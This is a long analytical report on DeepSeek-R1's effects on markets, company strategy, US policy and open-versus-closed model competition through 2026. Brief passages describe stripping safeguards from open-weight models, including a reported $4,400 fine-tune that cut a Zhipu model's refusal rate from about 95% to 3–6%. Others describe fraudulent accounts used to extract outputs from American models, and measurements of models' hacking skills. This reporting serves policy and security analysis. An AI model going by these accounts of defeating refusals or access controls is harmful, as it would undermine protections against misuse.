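On Monday 27 January Nvidia's shares fell 17%. Rai and Purnell put the loss at $589 billion, while NBC Los Angeles put it at more than $595 billion. Either way, it was the largest one-day loss of value for any company in history. NBC DFW reported that Dell, Oracle and the server maker Super Micro each fell by at least 8.7%. Chip, power and infrastructure companies together lost more than $1 trillion.

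The timing suggests that the release of the weights did not immediately trigger the sell-off. American markets had traded for four days since R1's release without a crash. Over the weekend, DeepSeek's app reached the top of the American download chart. Nukta attributed the sell-off to the free assistant. Hansen and Alpert (2025), in *AI Stock Rout*, connected it to DeepSeek's claim that it could perform advanced tasks without the most advanced chips.

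Both explanations would apply to a closed R1. But releasing the weights probably made the claim about chips easier to believe. If DeepSeek had offered only a cheap service, investors might have suspected that it was selling at a loss. Anyone with the weights could see how large the model was and how little of it ran for each token.

Investors were mainly betting that AI companies would need less hardware. They sold shares in companies that supply computing power, while Meta, which buys it, closed higher that day. If AI had needed fewer chips, companies with less money could have competed more easily, but spending on data centres might have slowed. So even if investors had been right, that would not have been clear evidence that the race was speeding up.

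Nvidia's shares rose 8.9% on Tuesday, but from a lower price, so they recovered only about two-fifths of the loss. A year later they stood far above their old level, according to Tufts University's *What We've Learned from the DeepSeek AI Shock, a Year Later*. The largest American cloud companies spent roughly $340 billion on AI in 2025, and the Tufts article concludes that R1 produced a media storm but "no changes in investment trends". The fall in Nvidia's shares is strong evidence that R1 surprised investors, but it does little to show that R1 changed what AI companies did.

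### OpenAI's promise to speed up

Axios' *Altman calls DeepSeek's R1 "impressive" and promises better models* reported that on the day of the market fall, Altman called R1 "an impressive model" and promised that OpenAI would deliver much better ones. In the same message he said it would "pull up some releases". He presented this as a response to a new competitor, so it is the most direct statement from any company that R1 affected its schedule.

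Altman did not say which releases he meant. The obvious candidate was o3-mini, a smaller and cheaper relative of o3, which OpenAI released on 31 January, roughly on the schedule it had announced before R1 appeared. OpenAI had said in December that the model might be ready by the end of January. BGR's *Forget DeepSeek AI, When Is ChatGPT O3-Mini Coming Out?* reports that on 17 January, three days before R1's release, Altman announced that the company had finalised a version and would release it in about two weeks.

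R1 may instead have affected the terms on which OpenAI offered o3-mini. On 23 January, three days after R1's release, Altman said that free ChatGPT users would get o3-mini. Three days later he promised paying subscribers 100 questions a day. Competition from a free model gave OpenAI a good reason to be generous, although it could have planned these terms before R1 came out.

OpenAI may have moved up other releases without saying so. Tangermann, in *OpenAI Staff Turn Guns on Each Other After DeepSeek Humiliation*, relayed a Wired report that people inside the company feared it could fall behind DeepSeek, partly because of a power struggle. That fear makes a faster schedule plausible, but it isn't evidence that any particular model came out sooner.

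Altman also conceded in January that DeepSeek had reduced OpenAI's lead. In the 2013 race model, a smaller lead would make OpenAI less careful. But OpenAI's lead over DeepSeek shrank because DeepSeek had built a good model, and it would have shrunk just as much if DeepSeek had sold access to R1 and kept the weights private. Separately, publishing the weights could bring other developers closer to OpenAI, though more slowly.

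The clearest change at OpenAI was modest. In early February it began showing o3-mini users a more detailed account of the model's reasoning, and Altman had publicly credited R1 with changing the company's thinking on this. OpenAI still withheld the full text of the reasoning, partly because competitors could train on it. R1's visible reasoning caused this change, and an R1 with closed weights could have caused it too if its app had shown the same reasoning.

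### Meta's war rooms

Meta reportedly set up four groups of engineers, which it called war rooms, to study DeepSeek's work. Two tried to find out how DeepSeek trained and ran its models so cheaply. A third looked into the data DeepSeek might have used, and the fourth considered how to redesign Llama. A Meta manager had told colleagues that DeepSeek's newest model might outperform the next Llama, according to a report by The Information summarised in *Meta is reportedly scrambling 'war rooms' of engineers* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025). Meta replied that it routinely evaluated all competing models.

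Publication probably made a real difference here. Meta would have worried about a closed R1 too, but its engineers would have had much less to study. They could run the model on their own machines and read how DeepSeek had arranged its chips. Bostrom expected this kind of help from openness, and Meta had enough hardware to use it.

It is less clear what Meta gained. Llama 4 came out in April with a mixture-of-experts design like V3's. Meta had probably chosen that design before R1 appeared, because only about ten weeks separated the war rooms from Llama 4's release, and DeepSeek had needed nearly two months just for the main part of V3's training. Meta could have learned from V3 or from DeepSeek's earlier papers, and the war rooms may have improved the details. Llama 4's disappointing reception showed that access to a competitor's methods didn't guarantee an equally good model.

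Meta's spending plan is even harder to attribute to R1. On 24 January, four days after R1's release, Zuckerberg announced that the company would spend up to $65 billion in the coming year, much of it on AI. Companies don't usually plan data centres on that scale in four days. Stargate, a $500 billion project to build data centres for OpenAI, had become public earlier that week. Both plans show that American companies were already racing to expand their AI hardware when R1 was released.

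### The turn towards open weights

In late January 2025, Altman said that OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" about open source and needed a different strategy, though he added that this was not its highest priority. Two months later he announced plans for an open-weight model, which became gpt-oss. Before that, OpenAI had argued against releasing such models, partly because Chinese companies might use them to improve their own.

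A closed R1 could hardly have prompted this change, because its success would have given OpenAI no reason to regret being closed itself. The timing also fits, since Altman made the remark while people were discussing DeepSeek's open release.

OpenAI also had other reasons for planning an open model. *Why OpenAI caved to open-source* (Goldman, 2025) cites people in the industry who thought DeepSeek was only part of the explanation. Some customers, such as banks, did not want their data to leave their own computers, and a factory might want a model inside a machine. OpenAI could not serve them with a closed model on its own servers. Naveen Rao of the software company Databricks did not see the plan as a big reaction to DeepSeek, and thought OpenAI wanted to win influence from Meta. Altman encouraged that view by mocking the Llama licence's restriction on the largest companies.

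R1 may well have brought forward a decision to release an open-weight model that OpenAI would have reached later. OpenAI did not rush the launch, however. It postponed gpt-oss in July to run more safety tests, because it could not take the weights back once they were released, and released the model in August.

R1 had a larger effect on openness in China. Chinese companies had kept most of their models closed before R1, according to Hugging Face's article. Baidu published nothing on Hugging Face in 2024 and more than 100 items in 2025. ByteDance and Tencent published eight to nine times as much as the year before, and Moonshot moved from mostly closed models to open ones. Moonshot released the open-weight Kimi K2 in July 2025, about six months after keeping the weights of Kimi k1.5 private.

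Hugging Face benefits when open models are popular, and its counts include small variants as well as important new models. Alibaba had been publishing its Qwen models since 2023, so DeepSeek was not the first Chinese company to succeed this way. Still, several companies changed course within months of R1, and the explanation makes sense. DeepSeek had shown that a company with little money for advertising could win worldwide attention by giving a model away, which a closed R1 could not have shown.

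These companies were already developing AI, so their move to open releases did not in itself add competitors. It did give every other developer a steady supply of new weights and papers, whereas a single release would soon have been out of date. R1's most lasting contribution to competition may be that it helped prompt this move.

Free models did not quickly take the leaders' customers, though. The Tufts article cites figures from OpenRouter, a service that connects developers to many models. Closed models kept about 75% of usage on the service in the year after R1, and Chinese open models mostly won users from other open models. R1 is therefore less likely to have forced the closed developers to hurry by taking their revenue.

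### Less time for safety testing

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time for safety testing its models from months to days. Chivers (2025) summarised the report in *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* and mentioned a former OpenAI researcher's warning about an arms race. If the report is right, this is the harm that premise 2 of the argument for blame requires.

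The connection with R1 is circumstantial. Altman had promised in January to bring releases forward, which leaves less time for tests unless they start earlier. The report appeared less than three months later. But Chivers does not mention DeepSeek, and OpenAI was also competing with Google, Anthropic and others that were at least as close to it as DeepSeek was. The fall in testing time from months to days also took place over several generations of models, most of which came before R1.

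R1 could not have shortened the outside testing of o3-mini. The external safety testers had finished their work by 17 January, when Altman thanked them, and R1 was not released until 20 January. R1 could have affected the testing of later models, but showing this would require knowing how long OpenAI had planned to test them before R1 came out. Shorter testing is also not always worse, because a company can automate part of the work.

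OpenAI changed its Preparedness Framework in the same month. The framework sets out which safeguards a model needs if it could help cause severe harm, for instance by making it easier to build a biological weapon. A new clause allows OpenAI to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the danger had changed, announce the adjustment publicly and check that it did not meaningfully add to the risk of severe harm. It also said its own safeguards would remain more protective than the competitor's.

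R1 would not have met the condition in this clause, because it was roughly as capable as o1, which OpenAI had rated below its threshold for high risk. The clause also applies to closed competitors, and it came nearly three months after R1, so the date alone is little evidence of what prompted it.

A more capable open-weight model could meet the condition more easily than a closed one. Guo and colleagues admit that people could fine-tune R1 in ways that remove its built-in protections. They rated the model's safety as moderate on its own and better with a separate risk control system that DeepSeek added. That system protects people who use DeepSeek's service, but someone who downloads the weights can leave it out. If a developer published a high-risk model on the same terms, OpenAI could cite the release to justify relaxing its own requirements, though it could still keep them.

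## How Washington responded to DeepSeek-R1

On 27 January 2025, the day Nvidia's shares fell, President Trump told House Republicans that DeepSeek's release should be a "wake-up call" for American industry. He also said that a faster and cheaper way of building AI could be good for the United States (Nolan, 2025, *Trump calls DeepSeek a 'wake-up call' for U.S. tech*).

By then Trump had taken highly visible steps to speed up American AI. On 20 January, the day R1 came out, he revoked President Biden's executive order on AI, which had required developers of the largest models to share safety test results with the government. The next day he announced Stargate, the $500 billion data-centre project. Meyer (2025) noted that the market shock came only days later. David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, said R1 showed that Trump had been right to revoke Biden's order, though R1 could hardly have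 caused that decision.

Other officials may also have wanted a measure for years and then used R1 to argue for it. Even where R1 did change officials' minds, it might have done so if DeepSeek had kept the weights closed and offered the same app and prices.

### Bans on the app

Texas banned DeepSeek's app from state government devices on 31 January 2025, and New York and Virginia did the same in February. In Congress, Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Darin LaHood introduced the No DeepSeek on Government Devices Act, which resembled a 2022 law against TikTok. They worried mainly that the app sent Americans' data to China. In April the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party called the website and app a "direct channel for foreign intelligence gathering", as CyberScoop reported. The committee also wanted to stop federal agencies and contractors from acquiring Chinese models,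 according to Gizmodo's *U.S. House Panel Says China's DeepSeek AI Is a 'Profound Threat'*.

R1 clearly prompted these bans, since few American politicians had paid attention to DeepSeek before. But the open weights had little to do with the bans. Someone who runs the weights on their own computer sends no data to DeepSeek, so a closed R1 with the same app would have caused at least as much concern.

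Senator Josh Hawley, who had co-written the 2023 letter to Meta about LLaMA, went further and introduced a bill on 29 January to prohibit Americans from importing AI technology developed in China. Critics pointed out that the bill might make it a crime to download R1's weights. Such a ban would have been a response to the release of the weights itself, but the bill did not become law.

### Did R1 show that chip controls had failed?

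The United States has restricted sales of its best AI chips to China since 2022. DeepSeek trained V3, the basis of R1, on 2,048 H800s, a chip that Nvidia could legally sell to China until October 2023. Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025), published two days after the market fall, argued that the controls might be speeding up Chinese progress, because engineers who can't get many chips learn to use them efficiently. American chip companies meanwhile lose sales.

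The best-known reply came from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*. He guessed that the cost of training a model of a given ability was falling about fourfold a year. DeepSeek had trained V3 roughly a year after comparable American models, and he judged V3 to be about a factor of two worse, so the trend would predict a training cost about an eighth of theirs (4 × 2 = 8). He wrote that Anthropic had spent a few tens of millions of dollars training Claude 3.5 Sonnet. If that means $30 million, V3's $5.6 million was about a fifth as much, a smaller saving than the trend would predict.

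Amodei expected companies to spend such savings on more capable models, so cheaper training would not reduce their need for chips. He thought that AI smarter than almost all people at almost everything would need millions of chips and would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027. He argued that smugglers would struggle to hide a hundred billion dollars' worth of trade, even though they can hide a billion. Export controls had let tens of thousands of chips reach DeepSeek, but they might still keep millions from China. If they did, only the United States and its allies would have such AI, at least for a while.

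Much of the dispute is about why DeepSeek was so efficient. Amodei cited an unconfirmed report that the company had about 50,000 chips of the H800's generation. Training V3 used only about 4% of that number, which makes a shortage of chips a poor explanation. But Nvidia had slowed the H800's connections to other chips to comply with the export controls, and DeepSeek's engineers worked hard to get around that limit. The controls may well have encouraged some of the efficiency, but that doesn't mean they sped China up. The same engineers would probably have built a stronger model with more and better chips.

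R1 gave both supporters and opponents of chip export controls a new example. Amodei, whose company competes with DeepSeek, had called for stronger controls a few weeks before. In April 2025 the government restricted sales to China of Nvidia's H20, a weaker chip that Amodei had wanted banned, but in July it agreed to let Nvidia resume them. R1's open weights mattered little to the debate or these decisions, except that they let outsiders check the model's size.

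Amodei denied that DeepSeek had achieved the kind of breakthrough that the Sputnik comparison implies, though he did not use the word. He called V3 "an expected point on an ongoing cost reduction curve". He found R1 less interesting than V3, because several companies could by then add reasoning to a strong model cheaply. He did consider it new and geopolitically significant that a Chinese company had been the first to demonstrate the expected savings. On this view, politicians who were alarmed by R1 were reacting to progress that DeepSeek had already made with V3 a month earlier.

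### The AI Action Plan

R1 probably influenced the AI Action Plan, which the White House published in July 2025. It did not prompt the plan itself, since the introduction, which Chiang reproduces, refers to an order that Trump signed on 23 January, before the market fall. But the plan's section on open models was a change of direction. It called for the United States to have "leading open models founded on American values".

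To help developers get computing power, the Trump administration proposed a better financial market for it, possibly with spot and forward prices like those for commodities, as Semafor explained. The administration also told the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to check Chinese models for alignment with Communist Party directives, according to CSET's *Trump's Plan for AI*.

Chatham House's *Trump's AI Action Plan seeks customers, not partners* (2025) interprets the support for open models as an attempt to reverse the international spread of Qwen and DeepSeek, which appeal to countries that want more control over their technology. Semafor reported that American start-ups' use of DeepSeek's open model had also disturbed US officials. If R1 had been closed, officials would still have had reason to want better American models, but much less reason to want open ones.

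But Washington had been warming to open weights before R1. Biden's executive order barely addressed them, though it covered any model trained with more than 10^26 calculations. Interconnects' *The White House's plan for open models* recalls that a later report from an agency in Biden's Commerce Department was far more positive. Meta had also campaigned for open models. R1 and Alibaba's already popular Qwen models may have helped turn a tolerant policy into an actively supportive one.

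### The distillation charge

Within days of the market fall, OpenAI said it had evidence that DeepSeek had distilled its models. In its April 2025 report, the House Select Committee said it was highly likely that DeepSeek had done so. In February 2026, OpenAI told the committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around OpenAI's access restrictions to collect its models' outputs, according to Just Security. Anthropic said the same month that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct over 16 million exchanges with Claude.

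That is about 670 exchanges per account. The total is 20 times the 800,000 examples DeepSeek used to teach its six small models to reason. If most of the exchanges went into training, the three companies could have learned a great deal from them.

In April 2026 Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, accused mostly Chinese actors of "industrial-scale campaigns" to copy American models (Axios, *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets*, 2026). A House bill would have the government identify the companies responsible and consider sanctions against them (Bloomberg Government, *US House to Weigh Penalties on AI Model Copying by Chinese Firms*, 2026). The Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill on 22 April.

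The NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) made a fuller accusation in a joint advisory on 8 September. They said that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI had extracted billions of tokens from American models, and that the Chinese government was likely aware of it. Some requests went through "transfer stations", resellers that helped hide the sender. The agencies also called DeepSeek's $5.6 million training cost misleading because it left out the cost of the data acquired through distillation.

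The advisory is weaker evidence about the original R1 than about later models. The agencies list twelve American models that DeepSeek allegedly distilled to train R1 and V3, but at least eight of them, including Claude 3.7 (February 2025) and GPT-5 (August 2025), came out after R1. DeepSeek could only have used those eight for updated versions of its models. The list does not include o1, the model that R1 matched, and the skills that DeepSeek supposedly copied include legal work and creative writing but not mathematics. The agencies also list gpt-oss-20b among the models that Moonshot distilled, though OpenAI had published its weights for anyone to use.

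DeepSeek answered the original charge in September 2025, when *Nature* published its paper. Its researchers told the reviewers that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models, and that any OpenAI model answers in V3's training text had come from the web. Other laboratories' success with the method makes their account plausible but can't show what DeepSeek did. The September 2026 advisory includes no replies from the six companies.

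If the charges are true, American companies helped competitors catch up just by selling access to closed models. DeepSeek's publication then made the results available to everyone. The House bill would punish the copying but not the publication, so it would apply equally to a Chinese company that kept its weights private.

### Kimi K3 and the July 2026 debate

Some officials wanted to restrict the weights too. In 2025 the Commerce Department considered putting several Chinese laboratories on the Entity List, a trade blacklist, and drafted supply-chain rules aimed at Chinese open models, according to Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026). The White House considered an order that would let American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed security and accepted liability for breaches. Other officials, who feared regulation would stifle innovation,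 blocked all these proposals.

The proposals returned in July 2026, when Moonshot released Kimi K3, which matched top American models in several areas. Trump's chief of staff and the Treasury and Commerce secretaries discussed sanctions, a blacklist and a ban on American cloud companies doing business with the Chinese developers. The Decoder's *Silicon Valley's rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans* gives this account, based on New York Times reporting.

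A ban on the weights would be hard to enforce. Kyle Chan of Brookings told CNBC, in remarks reposted by Slashdot, that a ban was impossible because the files are freely available, and that it could raise free-speech problems. Rules for hosting companies might work better for the largest models. K3's 2.8 trillion weights take up 1.4 terabytes even at half a byte each, so most businesses would have to rent the hardware to run the model.

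Much of the industry objected. On 24 July Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, shared Microsoft's letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), which opposed premature restrictions on open models. Its signatories came to include Google, Meta and OpenAI. Many of the signatories had money at stake. In *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available*, Forlini (2026) pointed out that Nvidia sells the chips that run open models and that companies such as Replit save money by building on them.

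Anthropic did not sign the letter. Amodei wrote that banning open models would be protectionist and ineffective, and that he cared more about limiting chip exports, preventing distillation and testing all models. The Times reported that both OpenAI and Anthropic had pushed for restrictions on Chinese rivals. That report is consistent with Amodei's position if the restrictions concerned chips and distillation, but it is harder to reconcile with OpenAI's signature on the letter.

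Other critics of a ban wanted a different restriction. Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* argued for testing every model, American or Chinese, for dangers such as help with cyberattacks and bioweapons, and making market access depend on the results.

Sacks, by then an outside adviser, drew much the same lesson from K3 as he had from R1. He thought the United States would win by continuing Trump's approach of encouraging innovation, infrastructure and exports, and he warned against "bureaucratic controls" (Axios, *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation*, 2026).

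The administration backed down for the time being and turned to making American models more competitive. Its voluntary framework for reviewing powerful models before release explicitly does not restrict open models after release, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). Officials were still negotiating separately over limits on the use of Chinese models.

Congress was also working on a bill to promote American open models. Gabe Evans's Open-Source AI Leadership Act, which passed a House subcommittee on 1 September, would require the Commerce Department to identify what holds back the use of American open models and help remove those obstacles. The department would also have to publish assessments of Chinese models' risks and compare their cost and performance with those of American models (Office of Rep. Gabe Evans, 2026). K3 can't have prompted the bill, because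 Chilson (2026) cited a draft of it in testimony on 30 June, more than two weeks before the model came out.

### The House chairmen's report

On 20 November 2026 the Republican chairmen of the House Homeland Security Committee and the House Select Committee on China, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, published the results of an investigation they had begun in April. They made five findings:

- American companies already use Chinese open-weight models widely, and much of this use is hard to track.
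- They choose these models because they are cheap, easy to customise and nearly as good as the frontier, and no American open model competes at the same price and performance.
- Much of China's apparent progress comes from distilling American models, and American firms help supply its training data.
- China distributes open weights deliberately, with state support, to make other countries depend on its technology.
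- The risks are growing as the models improve, and ordinary tests may miss differences in their behaviour and security.

The chairmen studied three companies. Airbnb uses customised Qwen models for customer support, including in an assistant that handles about 80,000 guest and host interactions a day. Anysphere built Composer 2, the main model in its Cursor coding tool, on a Moonshot model. The public learned this only after an outside developer identified the Moonshot model. DoorDash had made more than trivial use of 25 families of Chinese models, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026).

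Garbarino and Moolenaar compared this with Huawei and ZTE, whose cheap telecoms equipment spread through American networks until Congress had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace it. They argued that models pose a worse problem, because companies can adapt and rename them until nobody knows their origin.

Some of the report's evidence weakens the comparison. DoorDash said that replacing one model embedded in a larger system could take up to six months, but that it could switch models for most other uses almost immediately. Airbnb runs its models on servers in the United States. The chairmen cite reports that China has considered limiting foreign access to its best models. China could stop publishing new models, but it can't take back weights that companies have already downloaded.

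Their worry about misuse is harder to dismiss. In one assessment they cite, testers spent an estimated $4,400 to reduce the refusal rate of a model from Zhipu (also called Z.AI) from about 95% to between 3% and 6%. NIST had called the model the most capable open-weight model for cyberattacks released so far.

The chairmen made twelve recommendations. They want an American programme to build open-weight models, a standard for recording where a model came from, and a list of the AI components in each product. They would bar Chinese models from federal systems, federal contract work and high-risk functions in critical infrastructure. They also urged Trump to give American developers of open models access to federal computing resources and to have government agencies use their products, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US Republicans urge Donald Trump to boost AI to counter China models*. The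 administration was considering a milder measure that would require companies to disclose their use of Chinese models.

### Speed, restriction or a rival release

Officials asked for all three, but by late 2026 they agreed most widely on a rival release. Even the chairmen, who wanted to bar Chinese models from government work, made building an American alternative their first recommendation. One reason is that the government has little power over weights once people have downloaded them. Forlini recounts that in June 2026 it effectively forced two closed Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, off the market over security concerns. It could not have done the same to K3 after Moonshot published the weights.

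This agreement may keep the competition close. Chinese developers can download American open models too, so a programme meant to replace Chinese models would also give Chinese companies better models to study and build on. R1's release is partly responsible for this, because it probably influenced the Action Plan and encouraged other Chinese companies to publish their weights. But by 2026 officials were mainly responding to newer models that those companies had themselves chosen to release.

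There is less evidence that Washington's reaction to R1 reduced the time developers had for safety work. Trump's call to compete may have encouraged companies to hurry, but none of these measures ordered them to release models sooner or test them less. Trump did remove a safety requirement when he revoked Biden's order, but that was a week before he called R1 a wake-up call.

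## What measurements show about leads, prices and pace

Executives and officials reacted to individual models, but researchers have also compared hundreds of open and closed models over several years. Their results suggest that open-weight models usually trail the frontier by some months and cost far less to use. Nobody has yet measured an effect of open releases on how fast the frontier advances.

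### The lag behind closed models

Epoch AI estimates that the best open-weight models were on average four months behind the best closed ones between January and late May 2026. The estimate comes from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. Because models take different sets of tests and the tests vary in difficulty, Epoch fits a statistical model that estimates each AI model's ability and each benchmark's difficulty together, rather than simply averaging scores. Epoch set the scale so that GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, scores 150.

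For each day in the period, Epoch took the highest-scoring open-weight model and looked for the last date on which the frontier was not clearly ahead of it. To test this, Epoch recalculated the index many times from random resamplings of the benchmark scores, and counted the open model as having caught up if it beat the frontier model in at least 5% of the runs.

That rule favors open models. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 in April 2026, above GPT-5 but below the 153.5 that Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored the previous November. The two-point difference is small given the uncertainty in the scores, so Kimi may well count as level with Gemini under the rule. If Epoch had required the open model to score higher, the average lag would have been six months.

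In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the lag had averaged 3.5 months since January 2023, with a 90% confidence interval from 1.1 to 5.3 months. That doesn't prove the lag has grown since, because the estimate was uncertain and Epoch had averaged over levels of capability rather than over days. The lag also varied widely. Open developers took about 14 months to match GPT-4, while Llama 3.1 405B was level with the best closed model of its day on this index. In 2024, Epoch had estimated the lag at about a year.

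Open models may also be better at benchmarks than at real work. *How far behind are open models*, a 2026 post on LessWrong, compares when the first closed model and the first open model reached the same scores on 17 benchmarks. Open models lagged by four to six months on tests with public questions and by eight to ten months on tests with private ones. Developers can train on public questions, deliberately or not, and Epoch says its own figure may be too low for a similar reason. But part of the difference could come from the testing, because people who run private tests often use outside companies to host the open models, and some hosts run them badly.

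On both kinds of test, open-weight models were closest to the frontier around the release of DeepSeek-R1, and their lag has grown since. The lag measures only how good a model is, not the effect of publishing it.

Like Raschka's count, all these comparisons leave out unreleased models. Epoch notes that leading closed developers sometimes hold back their most capable models for safety, commercial or competitive reasons. If a company uses a model internally for three months before selling it, an open model that is four months behind the public frontier is seven months behind that company. Open developers also finish their models before they publish them, so the gap between the laboratories may be a little smaller than seven months.

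### Which rivals are closest

In the 2013 race model with public information, the leader's caution depends on its lead over its nearest rival, whether or not that rival publishes weights. On Epoch's index in spring 2026, OpenAI led with GPT-5.5 Pro at 159.4. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had 156.6, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 had 156.2 and Meta's closed Muse Spark had 155.1. The open-weight Kimi K2.6, at 151.6, was about eight points behind OpenAI. Without any open-weight models that spring, OpenAI would still have had three American competitors within five points. Open releases could have affected its lead only indirectly, by helping those competitors earlier.

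Open weights matter more to the gap between countries, because nearly all the leading Chinese models are open and the leading American ones are closed. Epoch AI compared the best American and Chinese models, open or closed, on each day from 2023 to late 2025. The Chinese models were 7 months behind on average, with a range of 4 to 14 months. The gap reached 14 months in May 2024, when a Chinese model first passed GPT-4.

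Before the release of Llama 3.1 in July 2024, the best Chinese open models were well behind the best open models from elsewhere. Since then, according to the LessWrong post, the lag has been nearly the same whether one counts all open models or only Chinese ones. Chinese developers therefore caught up while Meta was publishing its Llama models. Llama may have helped them get started, but higher spending on chips and staff could also explain their progress.

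### The lag in hacking skills

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) measures how far open-weight models trail closed ones in cyberattack skills, because the lag gives defenders time to prepare. While only closed models have a dangerous skill, their developers can monitor and block its use. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates a lag of four to seven months in mid-2026, down from six to ten months for most of 2025.

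AISI gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking an encryption scheme. GLM-5.2, which Z.AI released in June 2026, did about as well as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. AISI also had models attack simulated company networks. One of these attacks has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. AISI gives this result less weight because it has fewer simulated networks than short tasks.

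Other evaluators found similar lags. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a lag of six to seven months for GLM-5.3 in October 2026. It used different tests, so the higher figure doesn't mean that the gap had widened again. A Lyptus Research study, described in The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*, put the lag at 5.7 months. The length of the hacking tasks that frontier models could complete was also doubling every 5.7 months, so open models could handle tasks about half as long.

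GLM-5.2 had matched closed models released before April 2026, when Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 showed some of the biggest gains in hacking ability that AISI had recorded. AISI would not predict whether open models would make the same gains. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models. Every lag in this section gives the age of a closed model that an open one has already matched. Nobody can know yet how long open developers will take to match today's best closed models.

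### Prices and market share

Open weights have had a much clearer effect on prices. In *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) studied sales of model access through OpenRouter and Microsoft's Azure cloud service. They found that an open model cost about 90% less than a closed one with the same score on an index of benchmarks.

The main reason is that anyone with enough chips can download an open model and sell access to it. The number of companies doing this on OpenRouter rose from 27 to 90 in about a year, and at least ten of them offered each of the 14 most widely hosted open models. These companies compete by cutting prices, while closed developers usually keep a model at its launch price for as long as they sell it. Weighted by use, the chance of a price change in a given week was 10.5% for open models and 0.9% for closed ones.

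Despite the discount, most customers stayed with closed models in 2025. Open models' share of the tokens on OpenRouter remained below 30%. Eastwood's *AI open models have benefits. So why aren't they more widely used?* describes a study by Frank Nagle and Daniel Yue, who found that closed models had about 80% of the use, even though open models had about 90% of the performance of closed ones at release and cost 87% less. Nagle and Yue calculated that customers could save about $25 billion a year by switching wherever an open model was as good and cheaper. That figure leaves out the cost of switching, which may be one reason customers hadn't switched.

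Benchmarks may also miss qualities that customers pay for. *State of AI* (2026), another study of OpenRouter, compared different models and found that one priced 10% lower had only 0.5% to 0.7% more use. When Demirer and colleagues compared companies selling the same model, they found that use rose by slightly more than 10% for a 10% price cut. Customers seem much more willing to switch suppliers than models to save money.

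By June 2026 the shares on OpenRouter had reversed. The investor Tomasz Tunguz put open models at 69% of the tokens for which the type of model was known. Their share of spending was probably much smaller. If they still cost a tenth as much per token, it would be only about 18% (6.9 out of 37.9). OpenRouter's users are also mostly developers who can switch models easily. Among American businesses more broadly, Anthropic and OpenAI still dominated purchases in August, with at least a minor shift towards open models, according to Fortune's *Chinese open source AI is starting to win over U.S. businesses* (2026).

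These figures give limited support to the idea that free models push closed developers to hurry by taking their revenue. In 2025 closed developers held their prices and kept most of their customers. They faced a different pressure, because the price of a given level of ability was falling fast. The price of matching the best models of 2023 fell about a thousandfold in two years. A journal version of the study by Demirer and colleagues, quoted in the German newsletter post *LLMs werden radikal billiger*, attributes the fall to more efficient models, better hardware, and competition, both among closed developers and from open models. A closed developer that wants to keep charging the same price has to keep releasing better models, and this would be true even if all its rivals were closed.

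Open releases added competitors, but most of the new organisations were competing for customers who wanted cheap models rather than for the lead. Of the 85 organisations whose models had appeared on OpenRouter by December 2025, 75 mainly offered open ones. The number of closed developers had stayed at ten since April. During 2025 the largest market share moved among Anthropic, Google and xAI, whose leading models were all closed.

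### What bond markets expected

Björkegren looked for an effect of openness on US government bond rates. In theory, long-term rates rise if people come to expect great abundance or the end of the world, because both make saving less worthwhile. An earlier study by Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi found that rates fell around the release of major AI models, almost all of them closed. Björkegren added more open-weight models, bringing the sample to 23 open and 24 closed releases between late 2022 and August 2025.

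He compared bond yields (the annual return to a buyer) 15 trading days before each release with yields 15 trading days after it. Long-term yields fell by about 0.1 percentage points around the median closed release and rose by about the same amount around the median open one. Taken together, the 47 releases had almost no effect.

The wide window allows for leaks before a release and slow reactions after it. Nvidia's shares, for instance, fell a week after R1 came out. But a wide window also takes in a lot of other news, and the windows overlap. There are 47 windows of 31 trading days in a period of roughly 700, so an average day falls inside two of them. Björkegren therefore also estimated the effects of all the releases jointly. Yields on 30-year bonds fell by 13 to 18 basis points around closed releases and rose by 11 to 15 around open ones.

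The difference between the two is the strongest result. If openness had no effect, a difference this large would arise by chance less than 1% of the time. It remained, though sometimes with less certainty, when he dropped individual releases or looked only at 2023 and 2024. The rise around open releases is weaker evidence by itself, because with windows of five days instead of 15, he could hardly distinguish it from the general trend in yields.

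Even if the pattern is real, it could have several causes. Investors may have expected open models to bring faster growth, or greater danger. They may have expected many more firms to borrow for AI projects, since a company that can download a model may want to buy hardware to run it. Expected inflation also rose around open releases and fell around closed ones, which accounts for part of the movement in bonds. Or developers may tend to publish open and closed models at different points in the economic calendar, in which case AI may not have moved the bonds at all. Björkegren checked whether the models' quality, distance from the frontier or Chinese origin explained the difference, but none did consistently.

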